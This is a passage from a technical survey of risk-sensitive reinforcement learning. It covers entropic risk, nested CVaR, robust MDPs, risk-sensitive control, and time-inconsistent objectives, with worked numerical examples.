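| CVaR | No probability may grow by more than a factor $1/\alpha$ | The worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, scaled up by $1/\alpha$ | 0.5; −5 (at $\alpha=0.2$) |
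| Entropic risk | Any change, at a price of KL divergence over $\beta$ | Each probability times $e^{-\beta z}$, rescaled | about 0.69; about −0.68 after payment (at $\beta=0.1$) |
| EVaR | KL divergence at most $-\log\alpha$ | The same tilt, with $\beta$ set so that the budget runs out; for a large enough budget, the worst outcome for certain | about 0.86; about −15.9 (at $\alpha=0.2$) |
| Worst case | Any change among outcomes the model allows | The worst outcome for certain | 1; −20 |
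| VaR | No opponent of this kind | None | none; 10 (at $\alpha=0.2$) |

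## Exponential utility and an opponent who pays to change the odds

In the previous section, the entropic opponent moved once and paid the agent for changing the odds of a single gamble. In an episode, an opponent can change the odds many times. An opponent with a fixed budget would have to plan its spending over the whole episode, but one that pays for each change when it makes it can treat each step separately. Of the four measures introduced earlier, only entropic risk has an opponent that pays this way.

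### The Bellman equation and its game

Take an episode of $T$ steps without discounting. After the first step the agent has earned $r_0$ and still faces the return $Z'$ of the remaining steps, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta(r_0+Z')}\big]=e^{-\beta r_0}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z'}\mid s_1\big]\Big].$$

The first factor is the same whatever the agent does later, so the agent can choose its later actions without regard to what it has already earned. Taking logarithms and working backwards from the end of the episode, where the value is zero, gives the risk-sensitive Bellman equation:

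$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta V_{t+1}(s')}\Big\}.$$

*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reviews this recursion, which goes back to Howard and Matheson, and notes that the best policy is deterministic. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of actions never scores higher than the best action in it.

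The term with the logarithm is the entropic risk of the next state's value. The variational formula for a single gamble therefore applies to it, with $V_{t+1}$ in place of the reward:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\min_{q}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}q(s')V_{t+1}(s')+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation of a zero-sum Markov game played in turns. In each state the agent picks an action, then the opponent sees it and replaces $P$ with $q$, incurring a penalty for the change before the next state is drawn. The opponent's best $q$ gives each next state a probability proportional to $P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta V_{t+1}(s')}$. This makes low-value states more likely, such as one in which a machine is worn out, even if nothing bad happens on arrival.

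*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes such a game for costs. The controller proposes a distribution over next states, and an adversary replaces it with another, incurring a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two. The next state is drawn from the adversary's distribution, so the controller can influence it only through the penalty for departing from its proposal.

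### Why a price splits over time and a cap does not

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, write the game differently. Their opponent chooses a distribution over whole trajectories at once and pays a single KL divergence at the end. The two versions agree because KL divergence obeys a chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,P_t)\Big].$$

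The opponent's total penalty for changing the odds during an episode is the sum of the penalties at each step, and the penalty for the next change doesn't depend on the penalties already incurred.

The CVaR opponent lacks this freedom. Its cap applies to the probability of a whole episode, which is a product over steps, so if it doubles the chance of one event, it has used up a factor of two and must account for that in later steps. When the lottery is played twice at α = 0.1, an opponent that splits its effort evenly between the rounds makes a second-round loss certain after a first-round win, but gives it a probability of only 0.18 after a first-round loss. The entropic opponent changes the odds by the same amount in both rounds, whatever happened before. Under the entropic measure at β = 0.1, the total scores −1.36 whether the agent applies the measure once to the total or again at every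 round. For CVaR, those two procedures gave −13 and −40.

EVaR's fixed budget brings the memory back, because the opponent has to know how much is left.

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) states the advantage as a principle of optimality, meaning that some policy is optimal for the whole problem and for every subproblem. This is generally false for other risk measures. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) attribute the popularity of entropic risk in dynamic problems mainly to its tractability. Tractability makes entropic risk convenient, but it is little evidence about whether an exponential describes how much anyone minds a loss.

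### What discounting does

Discounting breaks the clean split. If the agent applies entropic risk to the discounted return, the reward at step $t$ enters the exponent multiplied by $\beta\gamma^t$, so the agent behaves at that step as if its risk parameter were $\beta\gamma^t$. In the game, discounting shrinks the damage the opponent can do later but not the penalty it incurs for changing the odds. The penalty therefore grows relative to what the changes achieve, and the agent becomes closer to risk-neutral over time.

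Suppose β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. If the agent is offered the lottery now, it values it at about 4.0 and takes the safe 5. If the offer will come four steps from now, the agent plans with a risk parameter of about 0.033, values the lottery at about 5.3 in that step's rewards, and intends to accept. But if it restarts its calculation with β = 0.05 when the offer arrives, it refuses. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) calls decisions based on this kind of criterion potentially "completely irrational". That seems too harsh for an agent that sticks to the declining schedule, since its plan is consistent. However, such an agent must track how much time has passed, and its caution depends on when the episode began.

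Researchers have responded in several ways. Dvijotham and Todorov leave discounted problems out because they generally have no stationary optimal policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step. They treat episodes of fixed length, episodes that end at a terminal state, and average cost per step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz keep the whole-return objective and extend the state, and for entropic risk the current value of $\beta\gamma^t$ is all that the state needs to carry. A third approach holds the risk parameter at β in every step. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Porteus in 1975. The equation then becomes

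$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_\beta\big(V(s')\big)\big\},$$

where the discount applies to the opponent's payments as well as to the rewards. Mortensen and Talebi point out that this recursive form always has a stationary deterministic optimum. But its value is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted return. *Finite-Time Analysis* reports that it can stand in for the original criterion in certain problems with nonnegative rewards, where every stationary policy eventually reaches an absorbing state.

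### A control problem with noise

Jacobson's 1973 result concerns systems with Gaussian noise, and one step of such a system shows how it works. The outcome is now a cost, which the agent minimises. Let $x$ be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. The agent picks a correction $u$, Gaussian noise $w$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs the vehicle, and the next position is $x+u+w$. The cost is $u^2+(x+u+w)^2$. A risk-neutral agent minimises the expected cost, $u^2+(x+u)^2+\sigma^2$, by picking $u=-x/2$, whatever the variance.

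An agent with exponential utility minimises $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta\cdot\text{cost}}]$ instead. The Gaussian integral gives, for $2\beta\sigma^2<1$,

$$u^2+\frac{(x+u)^2}{1-2\beta\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\log(1-2\beta\sigma^2).$$

The last term does not depend on $u$. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero yields

$$u=-\frac{x}{2-2\beta\sigma^2},$$

which is $-x/2$ at β = 0 and $-2x/3$ at β = 0.25 and $\sigma^2=1$.

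Now remove the noise and let an opponent choose $w$ after seeing $u$, at a price of $w^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$. This is the entropic price in another form. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by $w$ produces a KL divergence of $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the opponent pays that amount divided by β. It therefore maximises

$$u^2+(x+u+w)^2-\frac{w^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

The opponent's best push is $w=2\beta\sigma^2(x+u)/(1-2\beta\sigma^2)$, which moves the vehicle further in the direction it is already off. Substituting this back gives $u^2+(x+u)^2/(1-2\beta\sigma^2)$, the same function of $u$ as before. The agent therefore chooses the same control in both problems, even though only one has random noise.

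The leftover logarithm comes from a second thing that the full entropic opponent does. Besides shifting the mean of the noise, it inflates the variance to $\sigma^2/(1-2\beta\sigma^2)$. No control can counter that, so it raises the cost without changing the decision. With $x=1$ and $\sigma^2=1$:

| β | Control | Opponent's shift of the mean | Noise variance under the opponent | Average cost in the model | Exponential cost |
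|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 1.56 | 2.05 |
| 0.4 | −0.83 | 0.67 | 5 | 1.72 | 2.85 |
| 0.49 | −0.98 | 0.96 | 50 | 1.96 | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | none is best | no limit | no limit | depends on the control | infinite |

### When the opponent becomes too cheap

At β = 0.5 the exponential cost is infinite for every control. A large push $w$ adds about $w^2$ to the agent's cost, and the opponent pays $w^2/(2\beta\sigma^2)$ for it. Below β = 0.5, with $\sigma^2=1$, the price exceeds the damage for large pushes, and the opponent stops somewhere. Above it, each further push earns more than it costs, so the opponent never stops. (At exactly 0.5 the game without noise has one escape. The control $u=-x$ leaves the opponent nothing to amplify, and the game's value stays finite. The exponential cost has no such exception, because the inflated variance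 is already infinite.)

The environment is unchanged at this point, and the best control still has an average cost of 1.5. But the agent can no longer compare controls, because they all score the same. If a designer keeps raising β to make a vehicle safer, the controller becomes more cautious up to a threshold and is undefined beyond it.

The threshold on risk aversion also depends on the noise and the episode length, which the designer may not control. It is $1/(2\sigma^2)$ for one step, so more noise lowers it. It also falls as the episode gets longer, because a push now affects later costs. The same calculation over two steps gives a threshold of about 0.29, and as the number of steps grows the threshold falls towards 0.25. A setting well below the one-step threshold can therefore be right at the threshold for a vehicle that drives all day.

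The order of play also matters here. If the opponent had to commit to $w$ before the agent chose $u$, the agent could cancel half the push, and the value would stay finite until β reached 1. For β between 0.5 and 1, the saddle-point gap is infinite.

An MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed number of steps cannot break down in this way. As β grows, its score falls towards the worst return the model allows and levels off. The breakdown requires costs that can grow without bound and noise with tails thick enough to make the expected exponential infinite.

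### Jacobson, H-infinity and the linearly solvable family

Jacobson proved the equivalence for linear systems with quadratic costs over many steps. The best controller is linear, as in the example, but it depends on the noise covariance, which a risk-neutral controller can ignore. The result also covers risk-seeking agents, whose game is the cooperative one. In the example, β = −0.25 gives $u=-0.4x$. The agent corrects less because the helper in its game also pushes the vehicle back towards the middle. An actor-critic by Zhang and colleagues, described later, learns to solve the linear-quadratic game.

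H-infinity control approaches the same game from engineering. It assumes no distribution for the disturbance at all. The designer asks that, for a system starting at rest, the total cost never exceed $g^2$ times the sum of the squared disturbances, and looks for a controller that achieves a small $g$. The opponent's price in the example has this form, with

$$g^2=\frac{1}{2\beta\sigma^2}.$$

Greater risk aversion therefore corresponds to a stricter guarantee. The strictest H-infinity design achieves the smallest $g$ that any controller can, and this corresponds to the β at which the exponential cost breaks down. The smallest $g$ is 1 for one step and $\sqrt2$ for a long episode. In the example, the control at the breakdown point is $-x$, and its average cost when $x=1$ is 2, a third more than necessary if the noise is Gaussian. Noorani (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Risk-Sensitivity*,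 complains more generally that worst-case designs of this kind offer guarantees but may be too conservative for practical use.

The example also shows the small-noise limit that Baras and James used to connect robust and risk-sensitive control. If the variance shrinks while $\beta\sigma^2$ stays fixed, the control does not change, and the leftover logarithmic term shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2$, so the exponential cost converges to the value of the game without noise. In *Risk-Sensitive Control on an Infinite Time Horizon* (1995), Fleming and McEneaney studied nonlinear systems that run forever in continuous time. They characterised the best long-run growth rate of the exponential cost as the value of a game that still contains noise. In the small-noise limit, they obtained a deterministic game related to robust control.

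Outside the linear-quadratic case these equations are usually hard to solve. Dvijotham and Todorov found a family in which they become linear. The controller in this family chooses the distribution of the next state directly, and pays for departing from the passive dynamics $P_0$, which describe how the system moves if left alone. The price is a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL divergence with a parameter that here equals β. If $c(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$ and $v(x)$ the optimal total cost from there until the episode reaches a terminal state, then for every β other than 1 the quantity $z(x)=e^{(\beta-1)v(x)}$ satisfies

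$$z(x)=e^{(\beta-1)c(x)}\sum_{x'}P_0(x'\mid x)\,z(x').$$

The solution also shows which player is stronger. The system drifts towards lower-cost states when β is between 0 and 1, and towards higher-cost states when β is above 1. At β = 1 the two players cancel out and the system moves as if nobody were controlling it. This convenient solution has two limitations. It requires a controller that can choose any distribution, which few machines allow. Raising β also changes the control cost, so solutions at two values of β are answers to slightly different problems.

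### Why exponential updates are unstable

All of this assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A learning agent sees only samples, and it can't estimate the logarithm of an average from a single sampled next state. With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves $V(s')$, so an agent averaging these updates would learn the risk-neutral value.

The usual remedy is to learn the exponential itself. For a fixed policy, $W(s,a)=e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the entropic value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, obeys

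$$W(s,a)=e^{-\beta r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s',a')\big],$$

and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. The trouble is the range of $W$. At β = 1 a return of 200 becomes about $10^{-87}$, which a computer working in single precision rounds to zero, and a return of −200 becomes about $10^{87}$, which is too large for it to store. The usual squared-error loss makes matters worse by multiplying in the exponential a second time when the algorithm computes gradients.

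The statistical half of the problem remains even with better arithmetic. The earlier action that yields 10 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 otherwise scores about −1,931 at β = 0.1. In a thousand plays, the agent has about a 37% chance of never seeing the catastrophe, in which case its estimate is exactly 10. If the catastrophe does occur, it outweighs everything else in the data, so the estimate depends almost entirely on an event the agent has hardly ever seen.

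Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, address the numerical half of the problem. An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Their critic outputs the exponent instead of the exponential. They also rearrange the gradient so that one factor always lies between −1 and 1. To keep the remaining exponential factor from growing too large, they subtract a constant from its exponent across each batch and clip the result. The clipping limits the weight of any one transition, so the trained agent may be less cautious than its β implies.

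Granados and Pacheco give β the opposite sign, but in the values below positive β means caution. They tried β at ±0.1 and ±1 in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Learning the exponential directly produced an optimal policy at one of the four settings, and the stabilised version did so at all four. They also ran the unstabilised equation, without neural networks, on a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff. Each move carried a penalty of 1 and the fall a penalty of 10, and the agent moved in a random direction with probability 0.2. At β = 1 the agent took a long detour around the cliff, and at β = −1 it walked along the edge. At β = 10 the values exploded and the agent never reached the goal.

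The larger tests used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Part of each track added random reward with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 for the first two robots and 7 for Ant, so a cautious agent should avoid it. The tests compared the new algorithm with three baselines over ten random seeds. Mean Gini deviation penalises the spread of returns, mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) penalises the spread of rewards, and R-AC is the earlier exponential actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues. The new algorithm mostly avoided the noisy regions and beat R-AC on every robot. It roughly matched MVPI on Swimmer and HalfCheetah and did better on Ant. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

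A longer version of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* compares its algorithm with R-AC on an inverted pendulum at β = ±1, where R-AC fails numerically. But the R-AC experiments on CartPole in Noorani's thesis use much smaller values of β, 0.001 for caution and −0.005 for risk-seeking. The pendulum test therefore shows that stabilisation greatly extends the usable range of β, but not that R-AC fails in the range its designers intended.

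### Learning the opponent instead

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, avoid the exponential by training a model to act as the opponent. Their algorithm, rsVAC, first fits a model to the observed transitions and rewards. It then trains a second model to make things worse for the agent, with a KL penalty for straying from the first. The actor and critic learn from transitions that the second model generates. In the risk-seeking case, the second model helps the agent instead, and each round of training, if carried out exactly, improves the same objective. The risk-averse case is a saddle-point problem, and Granados and colleagues acknowledge that they lose this guarantee there.

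They also drop the KL payments from the critic in their continuous tasks, because the payments destabilised training and seemed to have no effect on risk sensitivity. In theory the payments do affect it. An agent that faces the tilted odds without compensation gives up the lottery at a β of about 0.02, instead of 0.037. At a given β, the agent is therefore more cautious than it would be under entropic risk, which makes it hard to say which objective the trained agent has maximised.

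The experiments do show the right kind of caution. In one task the agent moves across a square 14 units wide, with noise in every step. If it leaves through the bottom, it earns more the closer it is to a side wall, but if it leaves through a side, it loses 100. Cautious agents (β = 0.5) mostly left near the middle, risk-seeking ones (β = −0.5) near the walls, and nearly neutral ones mostly in between. On noisy versions of InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, again with ten seeds, rsVAC reached higher returns than mean Gini deviation, an exponential actor-critic and MVPI, though MVPI also avoided the noise. These results, too, appear as curves. The 2026 paper does not include rsVAC among its baselines, so the two approaches have not been compared.

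Both sets of robot tests use a risk that is fairly easy to learn to avoid. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 reduces the entropic score by 50β per step, or 50 points at β = 1, and the noise is noticeable on almost every visit. Learning to avoid it does not show that an agent would avoid a region where one visit in a thousand ends in disaster, which is where exponential estimates are least reliable.

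### The same duality for policy regularisation

Many algorithms that make no mention of risk subtract a penalty when the agent's policy π departs from a reference policy $\pi_0$, and this penalty hides an opponent too. For a single decision with average rewards $r(a)$ and a penalty weight $1/\eta$, the duality between KL divergence and the exponential gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta}\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\big(r(a)-\Delta(a)\big)\;:\;\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\eta\Delta(a)}\le1\Big\}.$$

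This opponent changes the rewards, not the transitions, and it can lower some rewards a lot only if it raises others. Suppose the agent chooses between the lottery, which averages 7, and the safe 5, with η = 0.5 and a reference policy that tosses a coin. The best policy plays the lottery 73% of the time. The opponent lowers the lottery's reward by 0.76 and raises the safe one by 1.24, so both are worth 6.24 and the agent gains nothing by switching. This protects the agent if the designer misjudged the rewards, but not against the loss of 20, which affects the policy only through the lottery's average. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Noorani and colleagues derive that objective from the risk-seeking side of the exponential criterion, under assumptions they call heuristic. The same bonus can therefore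 be interpreted as pessimism about rewards or as optimism about how events will turn out.

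## Risk applied at every step

The CVaR opponent's cap covers the whole episode, so planning one step at a time is harder than with the entropic opponent. A simple remedy is to give the opponent a new cap at every step, regardless of its earlier choices. The agent then maximises nested CVaR instead of static CVaR.

### An opponent with a new budget at every step

With CVaR as the risk measure and a choice of action in each state, the recursion for nested risk becomes:

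$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big)\big\}.$$

The only random quantity inside the CVaR is the next state, so the opponent's cap applies to a single transition:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{q\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')\Big\},\qquad \mathcal U(s,a)=\Big\{q:\;q(s')\le\tfrac1\alpha P(s'\mid s,a)\Big\}.$$

The opponent moves after the agent and gets its full budget back in each new state. Over $T$ steps it can multiply the probability of a whole episode by as much as $(1/\alpha)^T$, while an opponent with one budget for the whole episode can multiply it by at most $1/\alpha$. Any other coherent risk measure gives the same equation with a different set $\mathcal U(s,a)$.

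### The same equation in robust MDPs

This is also the Bellman equation of a robust MDP. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) gave each state and action its own set of possible distributions and defined a policy's value as its lowest expected reward over all of them. The recursion depends on a condition called rectangularity, which lets the opponent combine any choice in one state and action with any choice in another, so its current choice doesn't limit its later ones.

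Two steps are enough to see why this matters. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the rewards of the two steps, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the opponent's choices. If every $q_1$ remains available whatever $q_0$ was, then

$$\min_{(q_0,q_1)}\mathbb E_{q_0}\big[R_0+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{q_1}[R_1]\big]=\min_{q_0}\mathbb E_{q_0}\Big[R_0+\gamma\min_{q_1}\mathbb E_{q_1}[R_1]\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the value of the next state. If $q_0$ restricted $q_1$, the next state would have no single value, because its worst case would depend on how the agent got there.

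Iyengar proved that, under rectangularity, the agent loses nothing by using only deterministic policies that depend on the current state (and, in an episode of fixed length, the time). With discounting, each application of the equation multiplies the distance between any two value estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the unique solution. If each state has finitely many actions, always taking the maximising action is an optimal stationary policy. With infinitely many actions, stationary policies can still come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

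The extra computation is small for well-chosen uncertainty sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, defined the sets by bounds on KL divergence, and their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. Iyengar objected that a technical report by the same two researchers gave the robust recursion without proving that it yields the worst-case value. That result requires some form of rectangularity.

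In *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), Osogami proved that minimising nested CVaR of cost over a finite number of steps is equivalent to solving the robust MDP with the cap above. The two problems have the same optimal action in every state, whatever the parameters of the MDP. Osogami proved this by showing that both problems satisfy the same Bellman equation.

Osogami also considered random costs whose distributions are uncertain. To guard against both kinds of uncertainty, the agent must first replace each step's random cost with its CVaR and then apply nested CVaR to the sum. Another theorem covers weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. Such a mixture can be useful because CVaR at a low α ignores good outcomes completely. If half the weight goes to the expected cost and half to CVaR at α = 0.1, every good outcome keeps at least half its probability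 in the model.

Nested risk has a recursive definition that is hard to interpret, but its equivalence to a robust MDP lets us read it as a worst-case average. The equivalence also means that fast methods for nested risk can solve the robust problem. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, extended the connection to general state and action spaces and unbounded costs, and showed that a stationary policy is optimal over an infinite horizon. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, also lists an equivalence between nested risk and a class of regularised robust MDPs that includes standard robust MDPs.

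But the same equation can be used with very different sets. Iyengar built his sets from data. For an action with $n$ recorded outcomes, the set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the observed frequencies is below a threshold proportional to $1/n$. Suppose again that engineers have seen two losses in twenty plays of the lottery. A 95% set built this way allows a loss probability of up to about 0.25 (a rough figure, because the threshold is a large-sample approximation). The lottery is then worth 2.4 at worst, so the agent takes the safe 5. If losses keep arriving at a rate of one in ten, the upper limit falls below 1/6 after about ninety plays, and the agent switches to the lottery. A CVaR cap, by contrast, does not tighten as data comes in. Osogami's theorem lets a designer compute both policies with the same program, but it is not a reason to use the same set for both purposes.

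### The equilibrium of the robust game

Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat the problem explicitly as a game between a controller and nature. They show that the game has a saddle point in every state and at every stage when nature chooses from a separate set of distributions for each state and action. For each state and action, let $q^*$ be the distribution in that set that gives the lowest expected value. It is nature's best reply to that action, however often the controller takes it. The controller then picks the best action against these distributions, and neither player can gain by changing its move.

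Both strategies depend only on the current state and stage, and they remain an equilibrium from any point in the game onwards. Game theorists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium, a term Ghaemi and colleagues also use for the solution of competitive Markov games. It is subgame-perfect because nature's strategy specifies the response that is worst for the agent, even after actions the agent never takes.

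Li and Shapiro also show that nature does no worse if it must choose all its distributions before the episode starts. The guaranteed value is therefore the same whether the probabilities change during the episode or are fixed but unknown. With rectangular sets, memory cannot raise this value, because even an agent told the worst-case probabilities in advance could do no better against them. Iyengar remarks that stationary policies are not optimal against fixed, unknown probabilities, since an agent could adapt to what it sees. Such learning helps when the true probabilities are better than the worst in the set, which is usually the case.

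Separating the sets by action can also give the opponent too much power. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors. An obstacle stands in the left one with probability $p$ and in the right one with probability $1-p$, and the robot loses 1 if it hits an obstacle. If the opponent may choose the distribution for each corridor separately, it can set both probabilities to 1, and the robot always loses 1. If the opponent must choose a single $p$ between 0 and 1 without seeing which corridor the robot enters, the robot can toss a coin and lose only 0.5 on average.

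The second version has the structure of an example by Li and Shapiro, in which the only optimal policy is randomized. Its set is separate for each state but not for each action, which researchers call s-rectangular. Such a game still has a saddle point if the set is convex, but may not otherwise. For example, if $p$ must be at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, the robot loses 0.5 when it commits first and 0.25 when the opponent commits first, so the saddle-point gap is 0.25.

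### The price in caution

Take two steps without discounting, each with a probability of 0.1 of losing 1. The total is 0 with probability 0.81, −1 with probability 0.18 and −2 with probability 0.01. At α = 0.1, static CVaR averages the worst tenth of these totals:

$$\frac{0.01\times(-2)+0.09\times(-1)}{0.1}=-1.1.$$

Under nested CVaR, the opponent can make the second loss certain, since $0.1/0.1=1$. It then makes the first loss certain too, so the score is −2.

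The difference grows with the length of the episode. Over ten such steps, the average is −1 and static CVaR is about −2.85, but nested CVaR is −10. The agent plans as if it would lose every time, an event with a probability of one in ten billion. Chow and colleagues call this kind of risk measure very conservative because it allows for the worst at each step.

A designer can raise α to compensate, but the right amount depends on the length of the episode. To match the static score at α = 0.1, the nested measure needs a level of about 0.18 for two steps and about 0.35 for ten. It is therefore hard to judge from a per-step α of 0.1 how cautious the agent is over a day or a year. For any fixed policy, nested CVaR at level α over $T$ steps is at least static CVaR at level $\alpha^T$, and the two are equal in the example. The bound holds because the opponent cannot multiply the probability of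 an episode by more than $\alpha^{-T}$.

Excess caution can also come from treating different states separately. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) warn that policies can become highly conservative when the opponent picks the worst case in each state without regard to the others. Fully general uncertainty sets, however, are intractable. They therefore propose a factor model, in which the opponent chooses a few common factors, such as how slippery the roads are, that determine the transition probabilities in many states. The opponent then can't assume ice on one street and the worst possible dry-weather traffic on the next. The factor model doesn't by itself stop the opponent from choosing the worst factors again at every step.

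Whether the caution is excessive depends on what happens after a loss. Planning for ten losses in a row wastes most of a robot's opportunities if it can recover from a bad step, but if one bad step can destroy it, an operator may want it to stay out of danger at every moment, however well the episode has gone. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* notes that worst-case planning may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one, but also that passengers are unlikely to be satisfied with a self-driving car that typically avoids crashes.

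### When the agent abandons its own plan

Nested risk is cautious, but it is time-consistent. Static CVaR can be time-inconsistent, as in the following example. An agent maximises static CVaR at α = 0.65. With probability 0.2, it receives −100 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it chooses between the lottery and the safe 5, as before.

Seen from the start, the worst 65% of episodes include all of the 20% that end in disaster, plus another 45% from those that reach the choice. If the agent plans to take the safe action, its score is

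$$\frac{0.2\times(-100)+0.45\times5}{0.65}\approx-27.3.$$

If it plans to take the lottery, 8% of all episodes lose 20, and the remaining 37% gain 10:

$$\frac{0.2\times(-100)+0.08\times(-20)+0.37\times10}{0.65}\approx-27.5.$$

At the start, the best plan is to take the safe action. But if the agent survives the first step and recalculates, the lottery has a CVaR of $10-3/0.65\approx5.38$, which is more than 5, so the best plan is now to gamble.

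The share of the lottery's outcomes that counts as bad has grown, although the lottery and α are the same. At the start, the disaster takes up 20 of the 65 percentage points, leaving 45 of the 80 points that lead to the choice. The agent therefore considers the worst 56% of the lottery's outcomes, which gives the lottery a score of 4.67. On arrival, the disaster can no longer happen, so the agent considers the worst 65% instead. The lottery beats the safe action when this share is above 60%, so the agent prefers the safe action at the start but switches to the lottery on arrival.

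Nested CVaR avoids the conflict by valuing the choice at α = 0.65 from the start, so the agent plans to gamble and then does. The agent is time-consistent, but it still takes the riskier action. This policy has a nested CVaR of about −27.0 and a static CVaR of −27.5, so the nested measure is less cautious here. Nested CVaR is often far more pessimistic than static CVaR, as the repeated losses showed, but because it can also be less pessimistic, a designer can't use it as a lower bound on static CVaR at the same α.

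### Three ways to act

An agent that keeps the static objective can commit to its first plan, even when a later calculation gives a different one. It can re-plan at each step and do whatever then looks best. Or it can predict which actions will look best later and take them into account when choosing now. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, trace commitment and prediction to a 1955 paper by the economist Strotz, who called an agent that predicts in this way "sophisticated".

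In the example so far, prediction makes no difference because the agent has nothing to decide before it reaches the lottery. Suppose that before the first step it can give up 0.1 of reward to remove the lottery. The committed agent keeps the 0.1 because it will take the safe action anyway. The re-planning agent also keeps it because it expects to take the safe action, but it gambles when it reaches the lottery. The predicting agent predicts that it would gamble, so it gives up the 0.1.

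| Way of acting | Pays 0.1 | Action on arrival | Static CVaR from the start | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | no | safe | −27.31 | −16.0 |
| Re-plan | no | lottery | −27.54 | −14.4 |
| Predict | yes | safe | −27.41 | −16.1 |

Commitment is best by the agent's original measure, and re-planning is worst. The re-planning agent has the highest average, but only because it takes a gamble that its original plan excluded.

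The predicting agent can be described as a team of players, one for each time step. Each player moves once, knows how the later players will act, and judges the outcome by the agent's criterion as it applies at that player's step. For a policy π, let $Q_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the score, at time $t$, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. Lesmana and Pun call $\pi^*$ a subgame-perfect equilibrium policy if

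$$Q_t^{\pi^*}\big(s,\pi_t^*(s)\big)\ge Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)\quad\text{for every time }t,\text{ state }s\text{ and action }a.$$

No player gains by changing its own move while the later players keep to theirs. With finitely many steps and actions, we can find a policy with this property by working backwards from the last player to the first. The players evaluate the same future differently, but none of them is trying to hurt the agent, unlike the opponent in a robust MDP.

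### Learning an equilibrium among later selves

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation and on the guarantee that replacing an action with a better one improves the whole policy. Lesmana and Pun point out that both can fail when the objective is time-inconsistent. Their method, backward policy iteration, still improves the policy repeatedly but changes what counts as better. A new action at time $t$ is an improvement if it raises the score of player $t$, given that all later players follow the new policy. The algorithm updates the last step first and never lowers a later player's score to raise an earlier player's. Lesmana and Pun prove that it converges to a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

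Mean-variance objectives show what the algorithm needs to learn. Let the agent care about its final wealth $X$ and maximise $\mathbb E[X]-\tfrac\beta2\mathrm{Var}(X)$. The variance contains the square of an expectation, so the score at one step isn't simply the average of the scores at the next. If $g_{t+1}$ is the final wealth expected at time $t+1$ under the current policy, the recursion is

$$Q_t=\mathbb E[Q_{t+1}]-\tfrac\beta2\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{t+1}).$$

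The extra term is the uncertainty that the next transition will resolve. The player at time $t$ counts this uncertainty as risk, but the player at $t+1$ ignores it because that player already knows the result. The algorithm therefore learns $g$ alongside $Q$. The general method uses similar corrections when players value the same rewards differently, as in hyperbolic discounting, where an agent is more impatient about the near future than the far future.

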